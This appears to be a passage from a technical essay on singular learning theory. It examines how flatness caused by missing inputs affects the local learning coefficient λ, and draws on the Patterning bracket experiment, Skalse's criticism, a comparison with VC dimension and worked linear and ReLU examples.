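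Wang and Murfet took networks that used each rule and measured how much their estimated LLC would rise if a given training string had more weight. Among solutions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. If extra weight on a string raises the estimate much more for one rule than for the other, it should therefore shift the posterior away from the first rule.

Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be valid without the two extra closing brackets at the end, and giving them extra weight raised the estimate for Nested. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length they contain more closing than opening brackets. Wang and Murfet expected "almost equal" strings to raise the estimate for Equal-Count.

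They generated more strings of both kinds, made one modified training set from each, and trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets. They also estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on all three.

| Training data | Estimated LLC of existing networks, compared with the original data | Mean accuracy of new networks on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
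| More almost equal strings | Lower for both, with the larger fall for Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with more almost nested strings learned Equal-Count. The almost equal strings did not raise the estimate for Equal-Count as intended, but they lowered the estimate for Nested even more, and more of the new networks learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method may be inaccurate for changes this large because it assumes very small changes to the data.

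In both cases, the difference between the two estimates changed in the direction that predicts the result. This is good evidence that the geometry of the loss on the training data can help predict how networks treat strings outside that data, but weaker evidence that the geometry caused the result. Extra almost nested strings also change the gradients, and they might simply teach the network to count. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis.

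The experiment also provides little evidence about flatness caused by missing inputs. *Patterning* describes almost nested strings as relatively rare in the original data, not absent. If the new data only made existing strings more common, and both solutions fit the labels exactly, then λ at each solution stayed the same and only the finite-tolerance estimates changed. Strings with equal counts in an invalid order were missing. Their absence allowed both rules to fit, which is different from making a direction flat around either solution.

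### The case against including it

For the first layer, the objection is that this flatness cannot reflect anything the network learned. If the inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace, the same h(d − r) weight directions are free at the random initial weights and after training. They would also be free if the network had trained on random labels.

Murfet's view of the theory supports this objection. He tells Filan that symmetries such as ReLU rescaling are "boring", and that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy. Like those symmetries, free first-layer weights don't distinguish solutions, although the data rather than the architecture makes them free.

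Bushnaq and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that free parameters make it harder to see the algorithm a network uses. They therefore look for a description that leaves those parameters out. This is easy in the first layer, where replacing the weight matrix W with WU, its action on the subspace, still completely describes the network's computation on the data. But this description does not determine the output for inputs outside the subspace, which can also depend on the weights left out. Whether to leave those weights out therefore depends on which inputs the interpretation needs to cover.

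These cases are easy to confuse. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, for example, lists rescaling and other redundancies together with parts of a network that no training example uses, and says that all of them let parameters change without affecting the network's function. For the unused parts, this is true only on the training data.

The data also matters in Skalse's main example, a model that computes

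f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because more parameter directions leave x⁴ unchanged, so a preference for low λ would favour a needlessly complicated function.

But if that example is the only data, the loss depends only on f(1), the sum of the five coefficients. Because θ₁ appears in this sum by itself, we can use f(1) as a coordinate near any solution. The loss rises quadratically in that coordinate and is flat in the other 14, so λ = ½ for the constant, for x⁴, and for every other polynomial that fits.

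Suppose instead that the inputs fill an interval and the target is 1, x, x², x³ or x⁴. Each of the five coefficients then adds ½ to λ, so λ = 5/2 for all five targets. (The multiplicity, which has a smaller effect on the free energy, can still differ.)

The example therefore doesn't show that low λ favours x⁴, but it does support Skalse's broader point that λ alone cannot explain which function a network learns. With one data point, 14 of the 15 directions are flat, and λ does not favour any of the functions that fit. The choice between them depends on the prior and on how parameters map to functions, which Skalse says the theory leaves out.

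One suggestion from the online debates about the theory is to treat two settings of the weights as the same solution only if they give the same hidden activations on the training data, not just the same outputs. Settings that differ only in free first-layer weights would still count as the same solution, because changing those weights does not change any activation on that data.

The argument that the flatness exists before training doesn't extend to deeper layers. In Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' networks, training created flatness that was specific to digit images, so flatness can be caused by the data and still be acquired during training.

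Flatness that occurs only at some settings of the weights may or may not be data-induced, so we also cannot use this property to identify data-induced flatness. A reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* calls such symmetries local and describes them as more interesting than those present everywhere. Its example is a ReLU network with one input, whose output is a chain of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the breakpoint between them can slide along that line without changing the function. A breakpoint beyond all the training data can also slide without changing the training loss until it reaches the data. This flatness is also local, but it is data-induced because moving the breakpoint changes the output on inputs beyond the data.

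### Dependence on the true distribution

A commenter on Hoogland's post objected more generally that λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in advance. The commenter contrasted λ with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible assignment of labels. The VC dimension does not depend on the true labels or on how often each input occurs. The commenter argued that a theory of generalisation should predict whether a learning algorithm will generalise without relying on the answer the algorithm is trying to learn. If the theory needs only a few properties of the distribution, one would want a proof that a small sample is enough to determine them, though anyone who has a sample can instead measure the error on a test set.

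A defender of the theory replied that the VC dimension gives a worst-case guarantee. Neural networks can fit random labels, so the guarantee is too weak to explain why they do well on natural data. The defender argued that generalisation only makes sense relative to a distribution, and counted λ's dependence on the distribution as a strength. The defender conceded that proving what a small sample can reveal is an open problem, and that a test set is good enough for predicting error on the same distribution, but said the larger goal was to understand how a network's behaviour changes when the distribution changes.

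When flatness is caused by missing inputs, λ and VC dimension differ less than either side suggests. VC dimension doesn't depend on how often inputs occur, but it depends on which inputs are allowed. Classifiers that output the sign of w·x have VC dimension d if the inputs can be any vectors with d components, but r if the inputs must lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Restricting the support of the data therefore lowers both measures, if the classifiers are defined only on that support. The two measures still differ because λ can also depend on the true relation between inputs and targets and, when the model cannot represent that relation, on how often each input occurs.

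The objection is stronger for inputs from outside the training distribution. Consider the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with noise of variance 1, where x₂ is zero in every training example. Suppose the true value of w₂ is 1 and its prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior for w₂ then equals the prior for any number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, λ/n gives an excess error of 0.00005 on the training distribution. On the input (0, 1), the Bayesian prediction is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, while the true distribution has mean 1 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is about 0.35, and more training data of this kind would not reduce it.

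The commenter asked for theorems about error on a distribution different from the training distribution. The defender replied that existing work concerned the same distribution, but another participant pointed to work by Watanabe that gives an upper bound on Bayesian error when the training and test distributions differ. In that work, lower-order terms that can be ignored when the distributions are the same become important when they differ. So even within the theory, λ alone does not determine how well a network does on unfamiliar inputs.

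### Separating the questions

These positions only partly disagree, because they concern different properties of a flat direction. The first is whether training created it, which one can test by comparing the network's initial and final weights on the same inputs. The second is whether it would stay flat on a wider range of inputs, which one can test by adding new inputs while keeping the final weights fixed. The third is whether it affects error on the same data. Testing this requires comparing λ with its value for an alternative, such as a network without the free weights or another solution that the same network could reach.

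| Source of flatness | Did training create it? | Would it survive wider inputs? | Does it affect error on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that is always zero | No | No, if the feature starts to occur | No, compared with a network without that input |
| Inputs confined to a subspace | No | No, and each added dimension removes h free directions | No, compared with a network that receives only the subspace coordinates |
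| A hidden layer that collapses inputs filling the space | Yes, if the initial weights were random | Yes | It can, if λ is lower than at other solutions |
| A symmetry of the data that the network has learned to respect | Yes | Yes, if the network respects it on every input | Yes, if it lowers λ |

The entry for the collapsed layer uses "can" because a collapse doesn't always lower λ. It does lower λ in the earlier ReLU example, where all 100 first-layer units respond to multiples of the same vector u and feed a layer of 10 units. With ten inputs and one output, the network has 2,010 weights. The collapse makes 980 directions in the second layer's weights flat, so λ is at most (2,010 − 980)/2 = 515. If the only flat directions came from rescaling the 110 hidden units, λ would be 950.

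In the linear network BAx, a collapse does not change λ. Suppose the inputs fill ten dimensions and the target has rank one. At the solutions with invertible B, the matrix A also has rank one, so the hidden layer keeps only one combination of the ten inputs. λ is 10 at these solutions, the same as for a target of rank two, where the hidden layer keeps two combinations. The flatness from the collapse is the same flatness that such linear networks always have, because A can mix the hidden units and B can undo the mixing.

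The quadratic model from the section on hidden layers is an example of flatness from symmetry. Its λ falls from 3/2 to 1 when the target is the same in every direction. A network might also respect a symmetry only on its training inputs, and the flatness could then disappear on other inputs.

Hidden units that are off for all the training data give a fifth combination. The one-unit ReLU network from the same section, with inputs 0, 1 and 2, has λ = 3/2 for its behavioural loss if the unit is on for exactly two inputs, and λ = ½ if it is off for all three. Training can move the network from the first state to the second. The resulting flatness would be acquired and would lower λ, but it would disappear if the data included an input that turned the unit on.

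Free first-layer weights are not learned structure, because training did not create their freedom, which depends on the absence of other inputs. But this is no reason to remove their effect from λ when the aim is to predict error on the same data. Flatness from a unit that training turned off is harder to classify. It results from training, but it describes how the network handles its training inputs rather than how it computes in general.

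### Which comparisons are safe

Suppose we measure λ on the same data for two trained networks with the same architecture. Each network's λ equals that of a smaller network that receives only the r coordinates in which the inputs vary, by the first-layer reduction. The free first-layer weights add nothing to either λ, so they cannot explain a difference between the two values. The same holds for one network at two points in training, provided λ exists at both. Using the behavioural loss ensures that it does.

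This fits the suggestion in the reply about local symmetries to measure λ relative to its largest value in the model class. We can apply this to the solutions of BAx for a rank-one target.

| | Inputs fill 10 dimensions | Inputs fill a 3-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|
| λ with invertible B | 10 | 3 |
| λ with singular B | 6 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 4 | 0.5 |

When the inputs lie in the subspace, 14 of the 24 weights are free at both kinds of solution, so they add nothing to the difference of 0.5 in λ. But the difference still depends on the data, since it is 4 when the inputs fill the space. At n = 10,000, a difference of 4 changes the free energy by about 37, and a difference of 0.5 changes it by about 4.6. Ignoring constant factors, the posterior favours singular B by about 10¹⁶ to 1 when the inputs fill the space, but only by about 100 to 1 when they lie in the subspace. So although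 the free first-layer weights don't favour either solution, restricting the inputs can greatly weaken a preference that exists for another reason.

Comparing λ across datasets is therefore much less safe. We cannot conclude from the two values for singular B that the network has a simpler mechanism for the second dataset, because the same weights can give both. We also cannot correct for the 14 free weights by adding ½ for each, since that gives the right answer only for invertible B. Even changes in λ during training are hard to compare, because a move from invertible to singular B would lower λ by 4 on one dataset and by 0.5 on the other.

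*Patterning* partly avoids this problem by comparing two solutions on each dataset before comparing datasets. If the difference between the solutions changes, the data has changed their relative standing. The difference alone does not show why, since in BAx it shrinks from 4 to 0.5 only because the inputs vary in fewer directions.

Dividing 2λ by the number of parameters P can also mislead. With singular B, the ratio is 12/24 = 0.5 when the inputs fill the space and 5/24 ≈ 0.21 when they lie in the subspace, so the network seems to use its parameters much less fully on the second dataset. But the loss on that dataset depends on only ten parameters, and counting only those gives 5/10 = 0.5 again.

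The parameter count causes a similar problem when networks differ in width. Suppose images with 784 pixels lie in a 28-dimensional subspace. Each extra first-layer unit adds 784 incoming weights and a bias, and 756 of those 785 parameters are free whatever the network learns. The gap between P/2 and λ would therefore grow quickly with width, even if the network used every unit. Comparing λ itself is safe if the aim is to predict Bayesian error on the same data, because the free weights do not increase λ.

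Two networks with the same architecture and data can still differ in data-induced flatness beyond the first layer, because their hidden units may be off on different inputs or their activations may span spaces of different dimensions. A difference in λ then reflects something about the trained weights, but finding out whether that difference would persist requires testing a wider range of inputs.

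Estimation adds another difficulty, because nearly flat directions do not cancel as exactly flat ones do when two networks are compared. Suppose the curvature along a first-layer weight is 0.001 because its input varies very little. Halving the unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights changes neither the network's function nor λ, but it raises this curvature to 0.004. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the weight's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.40, so 200 such weights would raise the estimate by 30. One check is to replace the weak input components with their averages for both networks and estimate the behavioural loss coefficients again. The corresponding directions then become exactly flat, so any remaining difference must come from something else.
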